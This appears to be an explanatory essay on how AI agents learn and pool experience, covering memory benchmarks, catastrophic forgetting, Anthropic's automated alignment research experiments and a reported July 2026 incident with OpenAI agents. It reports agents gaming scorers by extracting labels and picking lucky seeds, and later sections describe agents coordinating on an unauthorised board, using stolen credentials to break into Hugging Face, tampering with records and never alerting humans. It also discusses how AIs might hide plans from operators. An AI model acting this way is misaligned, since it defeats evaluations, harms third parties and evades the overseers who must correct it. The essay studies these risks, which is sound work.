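Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether contexts and notes work. The most careful of them, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), gives agents sequences of related problems in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a shop's database with a deliberately confusing layout. For instance, prices of electronics are in cents, while other prices are in dollars. An agent that discovers this early needs fewer searches later. Halfway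 through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

Each system also did every problem with no memory of the others. The measure of learning is

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without).

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The table gives the average gains over the six fields for some of the systems.

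| Model | Whole history in context | Model keeps a notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | 23.9% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% (Mem0), 14.6% (Codex), 8.6% (ACE) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested |

The memory system Mem0 automatically picks out and retrieves facts, while another, ACE, maintains a playbook of lessons. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in the context works better than dedicated memory systems. Their best result did come from keeping everything, but Mem0 did just as well with GPT-5.4, and Gemini did slightly better with a notepad. The sequences also had at most 90 problems, which was short enough to suit the context window. A year of work would not fit, so keeping everything would no longer be an alternative to taking notes.

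Even the best system made only a quarter of the possible improvement. Many of the agents formed a wrong belief early and kept it even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. In the disease studies no system learned much, apparently because chance correlations misled them. The models are a few releases old now, but a stronger model doesn't necessarily learn more, since Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6.

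*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests newer models on 120 professional tasks. Each task has five levels, which an agent must pass in order, and later levels draw on earlier work. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent keeps its memories and skill files, which are saved instructions for a kind of task. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

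These scores reflect both ability and learning. An agent that learned nothing and had a fixed 76% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 47% of the levels and finish 25% of the tasks, which is very close to the actual results. But later levels are harder by design, so a steady pass rate could hide some learning. A second attempt after feedback raised the typical system's score by 5.3 percentage points. This is evidence that agents can use a correction, but weaker evidence that they retain it.

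*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has a design that could separate the two. It compares agents that work through sequences of 100 tasks, and may write or edit skill files after each one, with agents that do the same tasks independently. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) extends the idea to machine-learning research. But all of these benchmarks follow one agent through a series of tasks, and none measures how well thousands of instances learn from each other.

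### Why new training overwrites old skills

Instead of relying on notes, developers could train the model on what its instances learn. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material makes a network worse at tasks it could already do. Researchers described this in 1989, and it still affects large language models.

A model with three weights is enough to show the mechanism. It computes

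output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃,

and its weights are 1, 1 and 0. It has learned to answer 2 to the input (1, 1, 0). Now it has to learn to answer 3 to the input (1, 0, 1), for which it currently gives 1. Ordinary training raises *w*₁ and *w*₃ equally, because both affect the answer, and stops at weights of 2, 1 and 1. The new answer is right, but the model now gives 3 to the old input instead of 2.

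The model could have learned the new answer without losing the old one. If training had changed only *w*₃, from 0 to 2, the new answer would be 3 and the old one still 2. Ordinary training doesn't find this solution because nothing in the new example shows that the old answer depends on *w*₁. A large model has billions of weights, most of which serve many purposes, so learning something new can damage unrelated skills.

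The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training material with the new so that training repairs damage to old skills as it occurs. This works, but the more a model has learned, the more old material it needs to rehearse. Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. Turning the adapter off restores the original model, but the adapter has limited capacity and can still impair old skills while it is on.

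### Attempts to put lessons into the weights

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes notes on its implications, and the researchers train an adapter on these notes. The model then answers questions without seeing the passage. Notes that lead to better answers earn a reward, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

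The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passages themselves, and 47.0% after training on its own notes. In a second experiment, a very small model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose well. But the test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right training.

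The method also needs questions with known answers to determine what to reward, and an agent in an ordinary job usually doesn't have these. Learning to write the notes takes a lot of compute, because the researchers trained and tested 15 different versions of the model for each training puzzle.

Memory layers deal with forgetting more directly. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaced part of a small language model with a table of a million memory slots. Each token uses only 128 of them. When the model learns a fact, training changes only the 500 slots that the fact uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. This is the same as changing only *w*₃ in the example.

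Researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each in 64 wordings, then tested it on general-knowledge questions it could answer before the training.

| Method | Loss on the older questions |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 89% |
| Training an adapter (LoRA) | 71% |
| Training 500 memory slots per fact | 11% |

The memory slots also held the new facts at least as well as the other methods. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to already pretrained models and again found little forgetting, whereas training all the weights badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

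An 11% loss from one round of learning is small, but the losses could add up in a model that keeps learning. If the model lost 11% of its remaining score with every further thousand facts, it would keep only 31% of its old score after ten thousand, which 10,000 instances could collect in a day by learning one fact each. The loss might level off instead, and Lin and colleagues found that gentler training reduces it. However, their model had only 1.3 billion weights, and facts are easier to store in separate places than skills are.

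Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, makes some layers of a network change quickly in response to new information while others change slowly and preserve what the model already knows. A test model called HOPE, with up to 1.3 billion weights, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that it would be enough.

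Some narrow products already learn from use every day. Social media companies constantly adjust their recommendation systems to what people watch. Cursor, which makes a code editor, announced in 2025 that it was releasing new versions of its autocomplete model several times a day, trained on whether users accepted its suggestions. Everyone who uses the editor gets the new version, so what the model learns from some users quickly reaches all of them. This works because the suggestions are short and extremely numerous, and users judge each one within seconds. Few lessons in an office job come with such clear feedback.

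Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. But in October, the agents in *Continual Learning Exam*, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, still stored what they learned in memory and skill files.

### One lesson and 10,000 instances

Suppose a retailer runs 10,000 instances of a model to answer questions about its sales. One of them discovers, as in the test by Asawa and colleagues, that the database stores electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars. The lesson can reach the other 9,999 in three ways, which the table lists with rough estimates of their delays and costs.

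| | Shared note or skill file | Fine-tuning update | Next model's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds to minutes | Hours to weeks, mostly for testing | Months |
| Cost | Under a dollar, but again at every reading | A few hours on one chip, plus preparing the data and testing the result | Almost nothing extra for one lesson |
| Who decides | The retailer, which controls the shared files | The developer, or the retailer if the developer offers fine-tuning | The developer, with the retailer's permission |
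| What is lost | Whatever the note leaves out | Possibly some older skills | Most details of this database |

A note about the prices takes perhaps 40 tokens. If all 10,000 instances read it, they process 400,000 tokens, which costs about 40 cents at a dollar per million. Instances that are already working won't see it unless the software makes them check for new notes. When the retailer later converts all its prices to dollars, one edit corrects the file.

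The difficulty is the number of notes. In the example from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a single instance took 50 days to fill half a million tokens with memories. At the same rate, 10,000 instances sharing one memory of that size would fill it in about seven minutes. Nearly everything would have to go into documentation that instances read only when they search it, and an instance that doesn't suspect a problem with the prices has no reason to search. Someone also has to remove notes that are wrong or contradict each other, since errors would spread to other instances too.

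Notes leave out reasons as well. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because its summary of the session didn't explain why they had made it. The retailer can avoid this by saving the full context of the instance that made the discovery and starting new instances from the copy. No human organisation can do this, and nothing in the context is lost, but the new instances get only one instance's experience. If each of the 10,000 instances had a context of 100,000 tokens, their combined contexts would total a billion tokens, a thousand times what a large context window holds.

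Fine-tuning takes up no room in the context, and the computing is cheap. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs 6 × 10^18 FLOP to train on 10 million tokens, or less than six hours on one H100 at 30% of its rated speed. Most of the expense is in writing the training examples, mixing in older material to prevent forgetting, and testing the model again. Few companies would do that for one fact about prices, so most would wait until they had enough other lessons to justify an update. If the database changed a week later, a company would have to retrain the model to replace the outdated fact.

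The next model's training data can hold far more than either of these, but lessons take the longest to arrive this way. In a comment on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the writer of Gwern.net notes that Claude Opus 4.6's knowledge ends in May 2025. Anthropic released the model about nine months later, in February 2026. Some lessons arrive sooner, because later stages of training can use newer material and developers now release models every few months.

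The retailer may well refuse permission. The large developers' standard contracts with businesses generally bar them from training on a customer's data unless the customer agrees. They can often train on consumers' conversations, depending on the user's settings. A company has little reason to agree if its competitors use the same model, and a hospital or law firm may not be allowed to. Training also risks exposing the data, because a model can repeat passages from it to people who should never see them.

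If the retailer does agree, the developer might create exercises in which a column has inconsistent units, but it probably won't try to teach the next model about one shop's database. After training on these exercises, that model would check units more carefully for every customer. It would still have to find out which of this retailer's prices are in cents.

These limits are weakest inside the AI companies. Anthropic owns the records of the tens of thousands of agents that do its internal work, and it can train on those records without a customer's permission. Experience of AI research is therefore easier to pool than experience of medicine or retail, which may be one reason for models to improve faster at AI research than at other jobs.

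### Who can pool experience now

The claim that millions of AI instances pool their experience is true of what developers do between releases. A developer gathers the records it is allowed to use, selects from them and trains a new model, and every copy of that model starts with what the model learned from them. This process takes months, and the advantage belongs to the developer, which chooses what to train on.

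Instances can also pool information quickly by sharing text. Only instances that share files can do this, usually those of one customer, and current agents make only modest use of their notes. Sharing text does not require fixed intelligence or identical weights, so models from different companies could do it too. People also share text through manuals and email, although they read far more slowly.

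Deployed models can't pool knowledge directly. One model's new knowledge reaches another only through text or a training run that someone else arranges. The closest thing to direct pooling is averaging the weights of separately trained copies, which requires control of those weights.

Premise 4 therefore helps a group of AIs less than it helps the operator they are acting against. The AIs would have to record a lesson about avoiding detection in files that the operator can read, or pass it to a later model through training data that the developer selects. Notes could still help with a long plan, because a new model can inherit them from an old one. Replacing the model wouldn't necessarily end the plan, though deleting or reading the files might.

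Faster updates would help the AIs more, but not equally with every skill. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argued that a company of AI agents could learn new jobs faster than people do even if it needed a thousand times as much experience, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. He made an exception for skills such as winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. Overpowering humanity is a similar skill. AIs could practise parts of it, such as breaking into computers, and simulate others, but they couldn't learn from a thousand real attempts.

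## Nine Claude agents sharing one research problem

Instances that can't change their weights can still write to each other. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an open problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI act as its makers intend. Each copy had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. They beat two human researchers by a wide margin.

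The problem is called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI that is better than they are at the work they are judging. To study this with existing models, researchers have a weak model stand in for the people. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The aim is to find a training method that makes the stronger model much better than the weak one.

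In this experiment the teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion, and the main task was to say which of two chatbot answers was better. The score was the "performance gap recovered",

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has a PGR of 0.5.

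Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the technical account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, less than half the minimum estimated above for OpenAI's agents.

The agents had some advantages in this comparison. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with the code for the methods the people had tuned, and they could submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that these submissions made the test set part of the search, so some of the 0.97 may come from the agents selecting lucky results. But the gap is too large for luck to explain most of it.

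Anthropic chose the problem because it was unusually easy to automate. A single number measured success, and each training run took less than two hours. Anthropic says the result doesn't mean its models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

### Gaming the score and leaving the test

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest.

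Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed no more than about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers then tried the two best methods on tasks the agents hadn't worked on. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on coding. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. So the best method may work at that scale, but nobody has shown that it does.

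The experiment also had no single-agent control. Nine agents did far better than two people, but one agent working for 800 hours might have done nearly as well. The result shows what cheap, tireless research labour can do on a problem where solutions can be scored, but it is weaker evidence of what the agents gained from working together.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A second study from Anthropic's research programme, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested some of this. Teams of five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each team worked for up to 48 hours, with a shared forum and a leaderboard. The best methods also reduced the faults in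 tests the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea once and never saw its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. This difference mattered more because the score was the geometric mean of the improvement on three to five tests, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. An agent could see that score and repair the method, but a person had only one attempt. On three of the seven faults, every human idea scored zero or damaged the model's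 general abilities.

The study's human researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of training. At $150 an hour, the two researchers' week in the April experiment would have cost about $17,000, nearly as much as the nine agents' entire bill, so the agents' advantage there was a better result for similar money.

Chen and colleagues also did one run without the forum, in which five agents working on flattery closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. This is the most direct evidence of what sharing adds, but it compares only one run of each kind. In early trials, Wen and colleagues found that agents did best when the software copied every finding into each agent's own files. When agents had to search a database, they typed a few keywords and missed findings they didn't know to look for.

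Cheating was less common than one might expect from the April results. A monitor caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in two-thirds of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Programming offers a larger example of copies working together. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. Bun's creator wanted to rewrite it from Zig into Rust, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he estimates that rewriting the 535,496 lines would have taken a small team of engineers a year. It took 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

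He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new language. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. The agents then translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the new version, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. At their peak, the agents produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

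The first full attempt went wrong within two minutes because the agents shared one working copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or erased everyone's unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands, then divided the work among four copies of the code with 16 agents on each. He ran about 50 such automated workflows over the 11 days and spent most of that time reading their output and correcting the process when it produced bad code.

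The translated code did not compile at first. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that fixing about 1,600 compilation errors took some 12 hours more. The agents then had to make the program pass Bun's existing tests, which contain a million checks. The result seems to work in practice, since Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code. Anthropic says its developers moved ten other packages, of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, within a month.

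Bun suited this approach in ways that many projects don't. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, the tests didn't depend on the programming language, and an agent could translate one file without waiting for the others. One engineer could supervise dozens of agents because he rarely had to judge a line of code himself.

### How far more copies can speed up a project

Amdahl's law, which Sotala applied to digital minds, limits this kind of gain because extra copies can't shorten the part of a job that can't be divided. If 90% of the work can be divided, nine copies finish 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/9) = 5 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish less than 10 times as fast.

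| Share of the work that divides | 9 copies | 64 copies | 1,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5 times | 8.8 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 8.3 times | 39 times | 91 times | 100 times |

In the Bun project, translation was the easiest part to divide among agents, and it took about two of the 11 days. Adding ten thousand more agents to the translation could have saved at most two days. The later stages also used many agents, but an error in one part of the program often has to be fixed before the next error appears.

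The law leaves out the time copies spend explaining things to each other and undoing each other's work, so real teams gain less than the table shows.

### Research that has no score

Some research is hard to speed up even with plenty of labour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personalities language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, further money for computing, and permission to start helpers. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

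The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of hours of experiments, although nearly all the AI researchers and policy experts surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experimental choices "bizarre", and the other objected that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed.

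Both agents began with ideas close to the authors' own. They abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Automated reviewers identified many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents added caveats to their claims instead of starting again.

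More copies would probably not have fixed these papers. Both agents could start helpers, but they finished with more than half of their model budget unused. They lacked the judgment to see that a question was still open, and a helper running on the same model may well lack it too.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and their reviewers, who had answered the same questions themselves, knew that AI had written the papers. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way, so the fault wasn't specific to Claude. Both models now have stronger successors. The study doesn't show how much progress in AI depends on questions like these. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores, Anthropic's two experiments are the better guide to what many copies could do.

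The two kinds of research differ in how easily someone can recognise a good result. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent. Nine attempts then have a

1 − 0.9^9 = 61%

chance of producing at least one success. This helps only if someone can pick out the good attempt. The scoring server did that for Wen's agents within moments, but for Kirgis's questions it took an expert who had worked on the subject for months. With no reliable judge, nine attempts give nine papers to read and no way to choose.

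*Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* describes a worse outcome. On problems where people can't easily check the answer, automated research may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer could then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. Running more copies would make this worse if people felt reassured by the amount of evidence that agreed.

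### Teams against a single agent with the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents fairly by giving both the same computing budget. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, in teams of up to four agents. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In others, they debated or a lead agent directed them. The table gives the average result for one agent and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

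| Task | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Over all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis gained most because one agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third studied operations. A typical Minecraft job was to look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object, and each step depended on the last. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the materials, even though every agent could already see the materials. It used up its budget on messages.

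Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table fits this only roughly, since the best team improved on office tasks even though a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. Whether a task can be divided seems to be a better predictor of whether a team helps. They tested models from 2025, but if the threshold holds for newer ones, small teams will become less useful on the same tasks as models improve.

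Studies from 2026 mostly find small differences. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared systems on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving each the same number of tokens for reasoning. A single agent did at least as well as a team. Tran and Kiela's theoretical explanation is that a message between agents can't contain more information about the problem than the sender had, and usually contains less. A single agent that uses its whole context well avoids this loss. The argument is weaker when a context is so long that the agent overlooks parts of it.

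*PACE* (2026) reports that in their data, teams led by 7.7 percentage points with only 100 tokens of reasoning, a limit that cut off the reasoning of both kinds of system. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent led by 2.3 to 3.5 points. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team with three roles gained 1.5 points, which is well within chance. Even with two to three times the computing, the team only matched the single agent.

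Some results favour teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared teams of agents with a single model on a broad set of exam questions. The single model answered each question many times and took the most common answer. For similar amounts of computing, a debate between agents scored 1.3 points higher than the single model, and a system that passes answers through several layers of models scored 2.7 points higher.

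These comparisons suit a buyer with a fixed budget and no deadline. A developer with a data centre may want a result this week and care little about waste, and one agent can use only so much computing in a week. *WybeCoder* (2026) measured how much computing a system can usefully absorb when it writes programs and proves them correct. After about 22 calls to the model, agents working in sequence did better to start a second, separate attempt than to continue the first, while a team that divided the proof into smaller goals and shared its progress reached that point only at around 1,200 calls. A team can therefore be worth using even if it achieves no more per token than one agent would.

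### Copies that have the same idea

The 61% chance in the earlier example depends on the nine attempts being independent, but copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. If nine copies have only three different ideas between them, the chance of at least one success falls to 27%. If they all have the same idea, it is 10%, the same as for one copy.

Anthropic saw this in the April experiment. Each of the nine agents in the main run began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking at the student's internal workings or giving some of the data more weight. A second team of nine received no suggestions and soon settled on a few similar methods. Its best score was a little under three times the human baseline, or at most 0.69, compared with 0.97 for the main run.

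In the August study, the agents converged even more strongly, and 98% of their methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own corrected answers. But teams that tried a wider range of methods did no better, and giving five agents different human ideas to start from didn't help either. Those ideas were specific, whereas the suggestions in April left the agents free to choose a method. Wen and colleagues had also found that specific ideas written in advance worked worse than vague directions. The faults studied in August were also well known, so the most obvious method may have been a good one. Variety should matter more on problems where the obvious method fails.

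Agents from different developers can add variety that copies lack. In *The Wealth of Agents* (2026), a group of agents from several developers was right 40% of the time. Adding an agent designed to complement them raised this to 53%. The new agent scored only 19% by itself, but it helped because it succeeded where the others failed. A tenth copy of an existing agent would mostly have repeated what the first nine could do.

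For the capped argument, this means a million copies of one model are less useful than a million different researchers on work that needs new ideas. The similarity matters little on work like the Bun port, where the method is settled and only more labour is needed. It can also be partly corrected with suggestions. Those that helped Anthropic's agents were only a few words long, and a lead agent could presumably write them for its own team.

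## How some 700 OpenAI agents came to act together in July 2026

The researchers gave Anthropic's research agents a forum, but copies that turned against their operator would have to organise themselves. The best evidence on whether they would comes from an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing in isolation found one another, built an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

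OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They traced about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

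The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, but only six days at OpenAI's offices. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. Wijk told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that this AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The counts of the agents' actions are therefore more reliable than the labels for their motives.

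### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it has to use to obtain a secret string called a flag. From 7 July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with a large enough budget to work for days. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are impossible.

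Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service, and that it could leave text there for them to find. It posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

The next morning a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and it became the main coordinator. It issued roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents specialised in recruiting volunteers, while others looked after shared files or led one part of the later attack. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from interfering with shared equipment.

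At first most messages were about solving the tasks as intended, but by 10 July most were about cheating. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce any flag. However, they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they wanted a general way to fool the scorer.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got data out of Hugging Face's servers, and another agent confirmed the method and shared it. By that afternoon a third agent was running its own commands on them, and most of the agents on the board had switched to the attack.

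Wijk and colleagues had an AI classifier label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
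| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of them, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records. The investigators concluded that the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the evaluation worked, since many agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution to steal.

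### How it ended, and who objected

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large group of agents, including the leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, when OpenAI was still unaware of its own role. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to other agents that were breaking into the company's own systems. The next day they connected this activity with the Hugging Face break-in, stopped the evaluation and dismantled the board.

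Agents had already been improvising message boards during training since May. On 27 June an alert led staff to a board in another ExploitGym run, and the team on call decided that the run did not need to stop. This makes Karnofsky's doubt that warning signs would be enough to prevent a takeover look more reasonable. OpenAI could have read the messages, which were mostly in abbreviated English, but it took 11 days to discover what the agents were doing.

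About 500 of the agents on the board never joined the attack, but few of them stayed out on principle. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, so only about 50 stayed out. Most of the other 450 had probably finished their runs earlier or arrived after the attack had faded. They exchanged hints, looked for ways to alter the programs they were supposed to attack, or tried to tamper with the records of their own work.

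Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. A fourth vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the email was never sent.

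No agent told a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered it, and those agents decided that reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.3% chance of reporting, the chance that none would was under 3% (0.997^1200). Copies of a model don't decide independently, so each agent's chance of reporting could have been higher than that. Still, a secret known to 1,200 people would be very likely to leak within a week. The agents' silence is the part of the incident that most helps Karnofsky's argument, though it would help more if they had had an easy way to report.

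### Duplicated and wasted work

The agents wasted the most effort because everyone on the board wrongly assumed that OpenAI was checking how they obtained their flags. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so they could have scored perfectly by submitting the flags they worked out in the first few hours. Even to cheat, they didn't need to do any of the things they did afterwards to fool the scorer, including attacking Hugging Face.

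They also got in each other's way. The main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Agents overwrote shared files that others had asked them to leave alone, and one gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky step before going ahead. One agent volunteered for an experiment that might crash its own machine, and never came back. Others spent days trying to predict when their machines would restart, and persuaded colleagues to hurry because they expected a wave of restarts, which did not happen.

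Nobody has measured how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them, and Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell. Some of it achieved things no agent could have done alone. For example, an agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scorer run. But one agent left behind a program that reported to the board, which let the others learn part of the command that started the scorer.

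It is less clear that breaking into Hugging Face took hundreds of agents. One agent found the credentials and the first way into the servers, and a second made the next major advance. Having many agents gave the group more chances to find such openings and let it exploit them quickly, but finding them depended on individual agents' skill at hacking, which is one of the things current models do best. The break-in therefore supports the capped-capability argument only to the extent that numbers and teamwork contributed to it.

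### Why the agents helped each other

The agents may have worked together because they faced the same problem, because shared weights made them think alike, or because they were loyal to copies of themselves. If they only shared a problem, we should expect them to stop helping each other when their interests conflict. If they only think alike, they can coordinate without much discussion, but they might all make the same selfish choice. If they are loyal to copies, we should expect them to help each other even against their own interests, and to favor copies over different models.

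The evidence that the problem mattered is very strong. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that models can solve. Agents with solvable tasks rarely appeared on the board, though they had the same weights and presumably the same loyalties. They may have finished before they had any reason to look around, which would also be a difference in circumstances.

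Self-interest doesn't fully explain the cooperation, though. Under Olson's theory of large groups, each agent should have used the others' discoveries and spent its own effort only on its own task. The investigators saw no such free-riding, and explicit trades of favours were rare. Agents often posted findings that were of no use to themselves.

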